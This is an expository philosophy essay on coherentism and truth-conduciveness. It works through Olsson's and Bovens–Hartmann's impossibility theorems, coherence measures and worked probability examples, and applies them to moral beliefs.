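In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from it. He recalls seeing an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom one night and dismissing it. A day later the boy came out of the room saying something like "snake", as small children do. A few days after that, Poston's daughter, who often played make-believe, said there was a snake. Poston then saw that the three events fit together, emptied the room and found a snake. In his view, none of the events had rationally affected his beliefs until he saw that they cohered, and then all of them became evidence. The theorem implies that reports which count as evidence together must also count individually, but not that they must count individually first.

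One objection is that a careful reasoner would have given the shadow some tiny weight from the start. Poston replies that a rational person may do so but need not. He compares the case to assuming that a coin is fair. If it then lands heads 723 times in 1,000, we should abandon the assumption. But someone who is certain that the coin is fair cannot learn otherwise by the usual rule for updating probabilities, which never lowers a probability of 1. Poston therefore uses a different rule, which allows a person who learns that the reports cohere to go back to her underlying standards of evidence and replace her certainty that the reports are worthless.

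Ordinary updating can capture most of this if we don't start out certain. In Olsson's model, two witnesses are either both perfectly reliable or both naming suspects at random. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and a 10% chance that the witnesses are reliable. One accusation raises the probability of the suspect's guilt from 10% to 19%, but the chance that the witnesses are reliable stays at 10%. When the second witness names the same suspect, the chance that they are reliable rises to 53% and the probability of guilt to 57%. This is very like what BonJour described, because the agreement makes truth-telling a much better explanation of the reports. But if the chance of reliability starts at zero, it stays at zero no matter how many suspects the witnesses agree on.

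So Poston is right that people can discover the value of their evidence by noticing that it fits together. The father who dismissed the shadow underestimated it as evidence, and he realized this because of later events. But by the standards he then adopted, the shadow had been some evidence of a snake all along. Similarly, a person who is certain that moral intuitions have no connection with moral facts might be too certain. Agreement among her intuitions would give her a reason to reconsider only if intuitions that track the facts would agree more than intuitions that don't.

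Poston also offers a model that keeps the usual updating rule and adds a separate proposition, C, that the evidence is coherent. He finds probabilities under which a single report has no effect when C is false, while two reports and C together raise the probability of the claim. His conditions on independence and credibility do not guarantee this result, since he gives other probabilities that meet them but under which two reports and C together lower the claim's probability. The model shows that learning that the evidence is coherent could support a claim, but not whether it does so for moral claims.

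Poston himself accepted in an earlier book, *Reason and Explanation*, that coherence cannot raise the probability of a belief unless the data have some initial probability. According to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, he held that merely believing something gives it some merit, which provides that starting point. A realist would need this merit to be connected to truth, but Caligula's beliefs would have the same merit simply because he held them.

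### Witnesses in Thagard's ECHO

Some defenders of coherentism prefer not to use probabilities. ECHO, a computer model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, bases coherence on explanation. It searches for the best way to divide a set of propositions into accepted and rejected ones. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other, while contradictory propositions conflict. A division scores better the more of these relations it satisfies. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that in this model agreement can create credibility that no belief has alone, which Huemer's theorem rules out in probability theory.

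When one witness of unknown reliability reports something, either the witness is reliable and telling the truth, or the witness is unreliable and saying something false. Each explanation accounts for the report and excludes the other, so they tie. Poston takes this to mean that the report has no credibility of its own. With two witnesses, we also have to explain why their reports match and why nobody has seen them together. Either both are truthful and independent, or both are misleading and have colluded. The first explanation comes out ahead with a score of 12.

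But a tie between truth and falsehood is more naturally read as an even chance than as no effect, and an even chance that Smith is guilty is far more than the initial one in ten. On Roche's reading of BonJour, a report that leaves only an even chance can still count as lacking credibility, and in probability theory, too, such reports can support each other. Poston finds no disagreement between the two approaches when the witnesses decide what to say by tossing coins. In that case he leaves truthfulness off the list of possible explanations, and ECHO gives no reason to believe what they say. So in ECHO, too, agreement supports a claim only if the reports might have occurred because the claim is true.

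The result also depends on nobody having seen the witnesses together. By Poston's count, collusion scores 11 and loses only because independence explains that fact. If people had seen the witnesses talking, collusion would explain that instead, the scores would be reversed, and ECHO would favour the view that both witnesses are misleading. This matters for moral beliefs because people who share them have often learned them from the same parents, teachers and books.

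## If each belief is somewhat credible, does more coherence mean a higher probability of truth?

Suppose a realist can meet Lewis's conditions: each of her moral beliefs has some individual credibility, and the beliefs are independent. Agreement among them then counts in their favour. But Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, and Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, prove that no coherence measure can guarantee that the more coherent of two moral outlooks is the more probable one. The proofs differ, but both rely on the fact that coherence depends only on the contents of the beliefs, while the probability that they are true also depends on how credible they are.

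### Two coherence measures

Olsson explains why the joint probability of several claims, the probability that all of them are true, doesn't work as a measure of their coherence, though it would be the simplest one. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects for a robbery, and two witnesses both say that Steve did it. Of two other witnesses, one says it was Steve, Martin or David, and the other says it was Steve, John or James. Each pair of statements has a joint probability of 1/10, because both are true only if Steve did it. But the first two witnesses clearly agree more than the other two.

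Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the joint probability by the product of the separate probabilities:

Shogenji(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

The result is 1 if the claims have no bearing on each other, more than 1 if each makes the other more probable, and less than 1 if each makes the other less probable. David Glass and Olsson independently proposed dividing the joint probability by the probability that at least one of the claims is true:

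Overlap(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This gives a number between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the claims are true in exactly the same circumstances.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.5 to Maria's verdict about the diary, 0.5 to her verdict about the phone calls, and 0.4 to both being right. The probability that at least one is right is then 0.6. The Shogenji measure is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and the overlap measure is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Tom's beliefs about diaries and refugees are unrelated. If each has a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true is 0.25. Their Shogenji measure is 0.25/0.25 = 1, and their overlap measure is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33.

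Both measures extend easily to larger sets, and both handle the robbery correctly. The two witnesses who name Steve score 10 on the Shogenji measure and 1 on the overlap measure, while the pair who half agree score 1.1 and 0.2. The measures differ when witnesses agree fully on something vague. If two witnesses both say that it was Steve, Martin or David, the overlap score is still 1, but the Shogenji score is only 3.3. The Shogenji score also grows with the number of witnesses who agree, so a third person naming Steve would raise it from 10 to 100. Olsson has suggested that the overlap measure captures how far claims agree, and that Shogenji's captures how striking the agreement is.

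Philosophers have proposed many other measures of coherence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus about which is best. The impossibility results do not depend on which is best, because they apply to every measure that uses only the probabilities of the claims and of their combinations.

### Tweety the penguin

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, quotes their example of a detective with good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder. The detective also knows that a credible witness claims to have seen Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. Then she discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has one more belief that could be false. Adding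 a claim to a list never makes the whole list more likely to be true, and usually makes it less likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a simpler story. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin.

To put numbers on the story, suppose Tweety is equally likely to be any of 1,000 pets. Of these, 480 are birds that can fly, 480 are flightless animals of other kinds, 20 are bats and 20 are flightless birds, including 10 penguins. The probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.02, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 0.01. Adding Rick's claim therefore halves the joint probability, but it raises the Shogenji measure from 0.08 to 4. (The overlap measure falls from 0.02 to 0.01. Adding claims to a set can never raise it, which some philosophers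 regard as a defect.)

Klein and Warfield's reasoning leaves out the evidence that Jane, Carl and Rick said these things about Tweety. Suppose they speak independently, and each is ten times as likely to make their statement if it is true as if it is false. Then we can multiply the number of pets of each kind by ten for every statement that is true of that kind.

| Kind of pet | Number | Weight after Jane and Carl | Weight after Rick as well |
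|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other flightless birds | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Birds that can fly | 480 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Other flightless animals | 480 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Bats | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11,620 | 20,620 |

After two reports, the probability that both are true is 2,000/11,620, or 17%. After three reports, the probability that all three are true is 10,000/20,620, or 48%. The larger set is more coherent by Shogenji's measure, and it is also much more probable. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a similar result that he and Bovens proved in 2002. A detective hears from independent and fairly reliable witnesses that a suspect drove away from a robbery at high speed and that he owns the right kind of gun. If another witness then reports that the suspect deposited a large sum in his bank the next day, the probability that all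 the reports are true can go up.

The probability need not go up, however. If Jane, Carl and Rick were each only twice as likely to make their statement when it is true as when it is false, the probability would fall from 4.0% to 3.9%. Whether the larger set is more probable depends on how credible the speakers are, and the impossibility theorems use the same kind of dependence.

Merricks has a different reply to Klein and Warfield. He thinks we should ask whether coherence makes particular beliefs more probable, since we aim to have true beliefs, not a system without a single error. A person could easily avoid error by believing almost nothing. The discovery of the twin makes it more probable that Dunnit is guilty, and it doesn't make any of the detective's other beliefs less probable. The Tweety example also supports Merricks, since the probability that Tweety is a bird rises from 59% to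 77% when Rick speaks. This is a fair answer to Klein and Warfield, but not to Olsson's theorem, which concerns two reports of a single claim.

### What truth-conduciveness requires

A coherence measure is truth-conducive if, other things equal, a set that it ranks as more coherent is always more likely to be true. A set's likelihood of truth is the probability that all its claims are true, given that someone has reported or believes them.

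Believers have to be careful about whose probabilities they use. On one influential view, to believe something fully is to give it a probability of 1, so by her own probabilities all of Maria's beliefs would be certain, however badly they fitted together. Olsson avoids this problem by using objective probabilities. Another solution is to use the probabilities of an observer who knows what Maria believes but has not yet decided whether she is right.

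Coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true only in favorable circumstances. Olsson notes that a good novel can be more coherent than reality. Both theorems therefore assume that the reports are individually credible and independent. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, illustrate independence with a murder case. One witness says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Even if the witnesses never spoke to one another, the fit between their reports is weak evidence if all three saw only the jacket and two guessed the rest. Similarly, someone's belief that secret listening is wrong isn't independent of her principle about privacy if she holds the belief only because she inferred it from that principle.

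The "other things equal" clause has to cover credibility. Otherwise a list of unrelated facts from an excellent witness would refute the link between coherence and truth. It is less clear whether the clause should also cover the prior probabilities of the claims. Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive*, discusses Shogenji's example of a very cautious person who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sometimes sleep, and that someone is humming somewhere. These beliefs barely cohere, but they are almost certainly all true, whereas medical science as a whole is highly coherent and almost certainly contains mistakes. Shogenji thinks the comparison is unfair because the cautious person's beliefs were much more probable to begin with. He would compare only sets of beliefs whose individual probabilities multiply to the same number.

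Under that restriction, a higher score on Shogenji's measure does mean a higher joint probability, but only because the restriction fixes the number he divides by. Olsson objects that the result concerns the probability of the claims before anyone has reported them. He also thinks the restriction removes part of what was supposed to be tested. Researchers testing a drug for high blood pressure should give all their patients the same diet, but researchers testing a way of life should not, because diet is part of a way of life. In the same way, Olsson argues, the prior probabilities are part of what Shogenji is measuring.

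### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

Bovens and Hartmann hold more fixed than Olsson does. They compare sets of the same size, with equally credible reports and the same prior probability that all the claims are true. They derive their theorem from a formula for the probability that all the claims are true given the reports.

Suppose there are *n* claims and one report of each. A report occurs with probability *p* if its claim is true and with a lower, nonzero probability *q* if its claim is false. Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to *a*ₙ.

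1. If exactly *i* of the claims are false, the probability of getting all *n* reports is p^(n−i) × q^i, because the reports are independent.
2. The overall probability of getting all the reports is therefore the sum of ai × p^(n−i) × q^i, for every *i* from 0 to *n*.
3. By Bayes's rule, the probability that all the claims are true given the reports, written P*, is a0 × p^n divided by that sum.
4. Dividing top and bottom by p^n leaves only the ratio q/p. Bovens and Hartmann define the reliability *r* of the sources as 1 − q/p, so each q/p becomes 1 − r:

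P* = a0 / [a0 + a1(1 − r) + a2(1 − r)² + … + an(1 − r)^n]

If *r* is 0, people are as likely to report a false claim as a true one, and P* equals the prior a0. If *r* is 0.5, the likelihood ratio of each report is 2, and if *r* is 0.9, it is 10. As *r* approaches 1, P* approaches 1.

Bovens and Hartmann apply the formula to two sets of three claims. We can illustrate their numbers with moral beliefs. Alice believes that it is wrong to eat meat, wrong to wear leather and wrong to drink milk. An observer suspects that all three beliefs are false. Ken believes that hospitals should consider waiting time, expected benefit and age when they decide who gets a donated kidney. The observer suspects that only one of these factors should count.

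| | None false (a0) | One false (a1) | Two false (a2) | All false (a3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's beliefs about animals | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ken's beliefs about kidneys | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Suppose Alice and Ken are equally reliable, with an *r* of 0.9. For Alice, the formula gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.00055), which is 0.61. For Ken, it gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.007 + 0.00005), which is 0.65. So Ken's beliefs are more likely to all be true, but if *r* is only 0.5, Alice's are.

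| Reliability (r) | Likelihood ratio of each belief | Alice's beliefs all true | Ken's beliefs all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The order changes because reliability affects which mistakes we should worry about. Very reliable people seldom get two things out of three wrong, so the main danger is a single error. The observer gives a single error a prior probability of 0.30 for Alice and only 0.20 for Ken. Less reliable people make several errors more often, so Ken's 0.70 prior probability of being wrong about exactly two things then matters a great deal. The two effects cancel out when *r* is 0.8.

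No coherence measure can rank these two sets so that the more coherent one is always more probable. A coherence measure uses only the probabilities of the claims, so it must rank Alice and Ken the same way whatever their reliability. But Alice's set is less probable than Ken's when *r* is 0.9 and more probable when *r* is 0.5, so either ranking is wrong at one of these values. Both of the measures described earlier rank Alice's set as more coherent. Her beliefs have an overlap of 0.11 and Ken's have 0.05. If the three beliefs in each set are equally probable, the Shogenji scores are 2.2 for Alice and 0.69 for Ken. Anyone who used either measure to choose between two highly reliable people would therefore choose the set less likely to be true.

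A measure could also give the two sets the same score. Olsson points out that the example does not refute such a measure if truth-conduciveness requires only that more coherent sets be more probable. Bovens and Hartmann instead require that a set at least as coherent as another also be at least as probable, so two sets with the same score must be equally probable at every level of reliability.

Giving tied scores to sets whose order depends on reliability doesn't help much. Suppose a third person, Lena, has a set of three beliefs with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25 of containing zero, one, two and three falsehoods, respectively. Her set is more probable than Ken's when *r* is below 0.5 and less probable when *r* is above 0.5, so the two must tie. Ken already ties with Alice, so Lena must tie with Alice too. But Alice's set is more probable than Lena's at every level of reliability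 between 0 and 1, and a useful measure should reflect that difference.

Bovens and Hartmann show that the problem also arises for sets of more than three beliefs. They take some probability away from the possibility that exactly *k* of the *n* beliefs are false, where *k* is at least 2 and at most *n* − 2, and give a third of it to the possibility that *k* − 1 are false and two-thirds to the possibility that *k* + 1 are. The prior probability that all the beliefs are true stays the same, but the order of the old and new sets reverses at *r* = 0.5.

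No such reversal can occur with only two beliefs. If two pairs have the same prior probability of being entirely true and the same reliability, the pair with the smaller chance of containing exactly one falsehood is always more probable. The overlap measure always ranks such pairs correctly, and the Shogenji measure does so if the two beliefs in each pair are equally probable. Reversals become possible with three beliefs because a partly wrong set can then contain either one falsehood or two, and reliability determines how much each possibility matters.

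Bovens and Hartmann compare their theorem to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. They think the weakest assumption is that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. *Why There Cannot be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (Hartmann and Bovens 2005) proposes replacing the single score with several numbers. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven 2006) disputes the theorems' assumptions.

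### Olsson's theorem

In Bovens and Hartmann's example, we know how reliable the sources are and their reliability stays fixed, whereas in Lewis's example we don't know how reliable the witnesses are and learn more about their reliability when they agree. Olsson's theorem applies to cases like Lewis's, and it needs only two witnesses who assert the same claim A.

Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and we don't know which. A reliable witness asserts A if and only if A is true. An unreliable witness asserts A with a probability equal to A's prior probability, whether or not A is true, much as someone might pick one of several equally likely suspects at random. Each witness has the same chance of being reliable, independently of the other.

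Let *h* be the prior probability of A, and let *s* be the chance that a given witness is reliable. If A is true, a witness asserts it with probability s + (1 − s)h. If A is false, only an unreliable witness asserts it, so the probability is (1 − s)h. Putting these into Bayes's rule for two independent reports and simplifying gives:

P(A | both reports) = [h + s(1 − h)]² / [h + s²(1 − h)]

Suppose both witnesses accuse Smith. There may be ten equally likely suspects, which gives a prior of 0.1, or only two, which gives a prior of 0.5.

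| Chance that each witness is reliable | Smith's guilt if there are ten suspects | Smith's guilt if there are two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A low prior makes Smith less likely to be guilty before anyone speaks, but it also makes unreliable witnesses less likely to agree on him by accident. Two witnesses who choose at random will both name Smith one time in four if there are two suspects, and one time in a hundred if there are ten. The low starting point matters more when the witnesses are probably unreliable. But if each has an even chance of being reliable, the rarity of accidental agreement matters more, and the accusation that started out less likely ends up more probable. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of a book by Bovens and Hartmann, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

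If each witness starts with a 10% chance of being reliable and they agree on one of ten suspects, that chance rises to 17%. If they agree on one of only two suspects, it barely rises, to 11%. (The rise was larger in Olsson's earlier example because there the witnesses were either both reliable or both unreliable.)

Since the witnesses say the same thing, the coherence of their reports can depend only on the prior probability of what they say. The Shogenji measure is 10 if there are ten suspects and 2 if there are two. The reports with the higher score are more likely to be true when the chance of reliability is 0.5, but less likely when it is 0.1. A measure that scored the two-suspect case higher would give the right order at 0.1 and the wrong one at 0.5.

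Olsson's proof covers any two priors. For a given *s*, the probability of A after both reports falls as the prior rises from zero, reaches its lowest point when the prior is s/(1 + s), and then rises again. That prior is close to zero if the witnesses are very unlikely to be reliable, and close to one half if they are very likely to be reliable.

1. Take two priors below one half, and suppose a measure gives a higher score to agreement on the less probable claim. Choose *s* so small that the lowest point lies below both priors. In that range a higher prior leads to a higher final probability, so the more coherent reports are less probable.
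2. Suppose instead that the measure gives a higher score to agreement on the more probable claim. Choose *s* so large that the lowest point lies above both priors. In that range a higher prior leads to a lower final probability, and again the more coherent reports are less probable.
3. So a truth-conducive measure must give the same score for every prior below one half. Suppose it gives a higher score to some prior of one half or more. For any fixed *s*, the final probability approaches 1 as the prior approaches zero, so there is some tiny prior with a lower score and a higher final probability.
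4. Suppose it gives that prior a lower score. As *s* approaches zero, the lowest final probability also approaches zero, so there is some small prior with a higher score and a lower final probability.

A truth-conducive measure must therefore give the same score whenever two witnesses agree completely, no matter what they agree on. Olsson calls such a measure uninformative in this situation, because we can't use its scores to tell which agreements are more likely to be true. The overlap measure gives 1 to every complete agreement, so his theorem doesn't rule it out. But it scores Alice and Ken differently, so Bovens and Hartmann's example shows that it isn't truth-conducive.

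One of Olsson's assumptions may not hold for yes-or-no moral questions. If we ask whether it is wrong to read a diary, people with no moral insight might say yes half the time, however improbable that answer seems to us. Agreement on an improbable answer would then be no rarer than agreement on a probable one, and the reversal in the table would disappear. This limits how often we should expect Olsson's reversal in ethics, but it does not affect the theorem. A measure is truth-conducive only if it works in every case that meets the conditions, so one kind of exception is enough to show that a measure is not truth-conducive.

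### What the proofs hold fixed

The theorems are logically independent, so someone who rejects one because of what it lets vary may still have to accept the other. Bovens and Hartmann fix the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that the whole set is true. Olsson fixes the chance that each witness is reliable but lets the prior vary, because he thinks it is too closely tied to coherence to count among the "other things" held equal. If we disagree and insist on equal priors, nothing is left to vary in Olsson's example, and his theorem has no force. But the case of Alice and Ken still stands, because their beliefs already have equal priors.

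A coherentist might object instead that we rarely know exactly how reliable people are. This objection applies to the example of Alice and Ken, whose reliability is a known, fixed number, although Bovens and Hartmann argue in their book that their result extends to uncertain reliability. It does not apply to Olsson's witnesses, whose reliability is uncertain from the start. But someone interested in one person's beliefs may care little about identical testimony, since a person's beliefs usually differ in content. Alice and Ken are the better example for that purpose, while Olsson's is closer to what happens in courtrooms and surveys of moral opinion.

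Olsson doubts that coherentists could avoid the problem by giving up probabilities. Thagard has argued that the approach behind ECHO and the probabilistic approach can in principle be translated into each other. Olsson takes this as a reason to expect the same difficulty in both, though he does not prove it. Thagard has also said it is unclear how to define a degree of coherence for a set of beliefs in his model.

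### How strong is the conclusion?

The theorems show that a more coherent set is not always more probable, other things equal. They leave open that it often is, and that coherence can raise the probability of a claim. In the Tweety case, greater coherence on Shogenji's measure went with a much higher probability. In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche defends the weaker claim that assuming a set is coherent makes each of its members at least a little more probable. *Tracking the truth by selecting good data* (2026) reports computer simulations in which the overlap measure did better than the other measures tested, provided the signals were not too noisy.

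Coherence guarantees a higher probability in one general case, when all the claims in a set are equivalent, so that either all of them are true or all of them are false. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula, such a set is more probable than any set with the same size, prior and reliability whose claims are not all equivalent. If Alice's three beliefs had been equivalent, with the same prior of 0.05 and an *r* of 0.9, the probability that all of them were true would have been 0.98 instead of 0.61.

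But the same calculation gives only 0.30 at an *r* of 0.5, so even perfect coherence can leave a set of beliefs probably false. This is a problem for Lewis because, as Olsson points out, he needed a high degree of coherence to make our memories highly probable even when we don't know how reliable they are. The formula shows that coherence can't do this for a fixed number of reports. Perfect agreement among three beliefs with a prior of 0.05 makes them only about 7% probable if *r* is 0.1.

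A moral realist who wants to compare outlooks therefore has to estimate how strongly moral beliefs respond to moral facts. Two people could agree about the prior probabilities of Alice's and Ken's beliefs and about how those beliefs bear on one another. But if one thinks people are ten times more likely to hold a moral belief when it is true than when it is false, and the other thinks they are only twice as likely, they should still disagree about whose beliefs are more likely to be all true. Measuring coherence more carefully would not settle their disagreement.

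## What evidential value does coherence keep after the impossibility results?

Despite the impossibility results, people constantly rely on coherence in science and everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts replies to these results into two groups. Some philosophers reject an assumption behind the theorems, while others accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth, or for some other use for coherence.

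### What should we hold equal?

Jonah Schupbach thinks that Bovens and Hartmann were wrong to compare only sets with the same prior probability of being entirely true. Shogenji's measure has that probability as its numerator, so anyone who accepts the measure will expect it to vary with coherence. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, defends a different list of things to hold fixed:

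- the product of the claims' separate prior probabilities, which is the denominator of Shogenji's measure
- the prior probability of getting all the reports
- the reliability of the sources, including at least how often they report a claim when it is true

With these fixed, a set that scores higher on Shogenji's measure is always more probable:

1. By Bayes's rule, and because the reports are independent, the probability that all *n* claims are true given the reports is P(all true) × p^n / P(all reports), where *p* is the chance that a source reports a true claim.
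2. The list fixes *p* and P(all reports), so this probability rises and falls with P(all true).
3. Shogenji's measure divides P(all true) by a product that the list also fixes, so the measure rises and falls with P(all true) too.

Stefan Schubert objected that the listed conditions fix coherence itself, which would leave no differences in coherence to compare. He began with two unrelated claims, each with a prior of 0.5, and witnesses who report a claim 75% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false. The chance that both claims are true is 0.25, and Schubert showed that raising it to 0.375 violates one of the conditions. Schupbach replied that lowering it to 0.17 violates none of them, so coherence can vary while the conditions hold.

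He is right, but the example shows how little the list allows to vary. If the joint probability falls to 0.17, one claim needs a prior of about 0.87 and the other about 0.29 to keep everything else fixed. If the two claims have to stay equally probable, the joint probability can't change unless the witnesses' rate of false reports does. Schupbach's list allows that rate to change. But for the joint probability to reach 0.375, the rate has to fall from 25% to about 16%, so the witnesses for the more coherent claims are also more reliable.

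Olsson would reject the list for another reason. He thinks we should hold something fixed only if changing it would not affect coherence, and on Shogenji's measure the separate probabilities do affect it. Schupbach replies that smoking influences what people eat, yet a study of whether diet affects lung cancer has to control for smoking. This is a good objection to Olsson's rule, but it is hard to say what should replace it. Schupbach recognizes that a rule that let us fix anything as long as coherence could still vary would let us fix either the separate probabilities or the joint one, but not both, and would give us no basis for choosing between them.

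Meijs and Douven also blame the requirement of equal joint priors. They compare three unrelated claims (this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, today is Thursday) with three claims about a bird (it is black, it is a crow, it has a lifelong mate). The claims about the bird clearly fit together better. Yet if both sets have the same joint prior, the unrelated claims are more likely to all be true at some levels of source reliability. Meijs and Douven suggest instead holding fixed the prior probability of each claim and the reliability of the sources.

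Their suggestion works for two claims at every level of reliability. They knew of no counterexample among larger sets but could not prove there was none. Bovens and Hartmann's formula makes it easy to find one. Suppose an observer gives each of Alice's three beliefs about animals and each of Ken's three beliefs about kidneys a probability of 0.4, treats the beliefs within each set alike, and thinks errors are distributed as follows.

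| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's beliefs | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Ken's beliefs | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Any two of Alice's beliefs make each other more probable, while any two of Ken's make each other less probable. Both the Shogenji measure and the overlap measure rank Alice's set as more coherent, but which set is more likely to be entirely true depends on the likelihood ratio for each belief. If the ratio is 2, the probability is 27% for Alice's set and 24% for Ken's. If it is 10, the probability is 73% for Alice's set and 82% for Ken's.

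Schupbach's conditions would exclude this comparison, because equally reliable people are not equally likely to hold the two sets of beliefs. We could exclude other counterexamples by adding more conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more things fixed risks making coherence truth-conducive by definition. Schupbach's proof comes close to this, since his conditions make both coherence and the final probability multiples of the same number. A realist who compares two actual moral outlooks will rarely find that all these conditions hold.

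Meijs and Douven also object that the reversals depend on how we define reliability. If a reliable witness is simply one who usually reports what is true, whatever else the witness reports, it is an open question whether the theorems still hold. But a witness who says yes to everything would be perfectly reliable by that standard. Meijs found a definition that rules out reversals between sets with equal joint priors, though he and Douven do not claim that this alone makes it satisfactory.

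### Must the beliefs be independent, and do only their contents matter?

Gregory Wheeler doubts the assumption of independence, arguing that the witness models built on it are a peculiar class and do not represent the range of options open to a coherence theorist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this notion of independence has proved fruitful in many parts of philosophy and computer science. That is a good reason to keep the notion, but it does not show that one person's beliefs are independent. Maria's principle about privacy, for example, may influence both of her verdicts.

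Wheeler's point limits what we can conclude from the theorems, but it does not refute them. Alice and Ken are still exceptions to the claim that more coherent sets are always more probable. Dependence between sources also often makes their agreement weaker evidence, as when one stranger at the bus stop repeats what another has said.

Huemer has similar doubts about independence. He also questions whether a set's coherence depends only on the contents of the beliefs or reports in it. The theorems need this assumption because they vary the reliability of the sources while holding coherence fixed. If coherence depended partly on where the beliefs or reports came from, varying the sources' reliability might change it too.

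*On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs* (Schubert and Olsson 2012) gives an example that supports Huemer's doubt. Two witnesses say that Jones committed a crime. A third says that the first witness is reliable, and a fourth says that the second is reliable. These statements fit together better than they would if the third witness had predicted wind and the fourth an economic depression. But in the standard model, Jones's guilt has no bearing on whether the witnesses are reliable until we know what they said. A measure based only on the contents of the statements therefore shows no more support between the accusations and the remarks about reliability than between the accusations and the forecasts. We see the better fit only when we also consider that the first two witnesses both accused Jones.

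People have beliefs about their own reliability. If Maria thinks her intuitions about privacy are usually right, this belief fits well with her verdicts, given that she has had many such intuitions and they agree. Schubert and Olsson think such cases cast doubt on how general the impossibility results are. They also see a new problem, which is that a person may then need to know a good deal about matters outside her own mind to tell how coherent her beliefs are.

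According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would lose too much by giving up the idea that coherence is determined by the contents of beliefs, because it is one of the clearest ideas we have about coherence. A realist who gave it up would also lose much of what made coherence attractive. She hoped to judge her moral beliefs by how well they fit together, without first finding out where they came from. She can't do that if their coherence depends on where they came from.

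### Does coherence usually go with truth?

Staffan Angere accepts the theorems but argues in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007) that coherence can still be a fallible sign of probability. He has also tested the idea with computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all the established coherence measures pass his weaker test, which requires that the more coherent of two sets also be the more probable in most cases.

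Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, compares coherence measures as rules of thumb for people who know only some of the relevant probabilities. When people know very little, all the measures he tested do about equally well. This is a modest result for coherence, since the claims' joint prior, the initial probability that they are all true, does about as well too. The measures differ more when people know more.

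What is true of most cases also depends on which cases we count. A simulation's programmer chooses a rule for generating the cases, but nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of the moral outlooks people might have.

Meijs and Douven propose a test of whether coherence is truth-conducive for a particular person in a given subject. Some combinations of claims seem more probable to her once she considers how well they fit together. She passes the test if those combinations are true more often than the rest. Meijs and Douven do not know whether anyone passes.

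In an experiment that Meijs and Douven discuss, people read a description of a woman called Linda. Over 80% then thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is a mistake, because a combination of claims cannot be more probable than one of its parts. Meijs and Douven suggest that the fit between the two claims may have influenced people's answers, in which case coherence misled them. In many subjects we could find out how often this happens, but to do so in ethics we would already have to know which moral claims are true.

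### Roche's argument for a small boost

Roche asks a question that does not require us to compare sets. Suppose all we know about a woman is that she believes some claim *p*. If we learn that her whole system of beliefs is coherent, should we become more confident that *p* is true? In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, he argues that we should:

1. If one claim makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. So it is enough to show that her beliefs are more likely to be coherent if *p* is true.
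2. If *p* is true, it is more probable that all her beliefs are true.
3. If all her beliefs are true, they are consistent. So if *p* is true, her beliefs are more likely to be consistent.
4. Coherent beliefs must be consistent. So if *p* is true, her beliefs are also more likely to be coherent.

Steps 3 and 4 need two further assumptions, because support does not always pass along a chain. If a card is a heart, it is more likely to be red, and if it is red, it is more likely to be a diamond, but a heart is never a diamond. To exclude such cases, Roche assumes that if some of the woman's beliefs are false, the truth of *p* does not make it less likely that her beliefs are consistent. He also assumes that if her beliefs are consistent, the truth of *p* does not make it less likely that they are coherent. He does not prove either assumption, but says that both seem to hold.

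The second assumption is open to doubt in ethics. Suppose morality consists of many separate duties with no principle behind them. Someone who recognises one of these duties might then be less likely to have a tidy moral outlook than someone who accepts a simple but mistaken theory.

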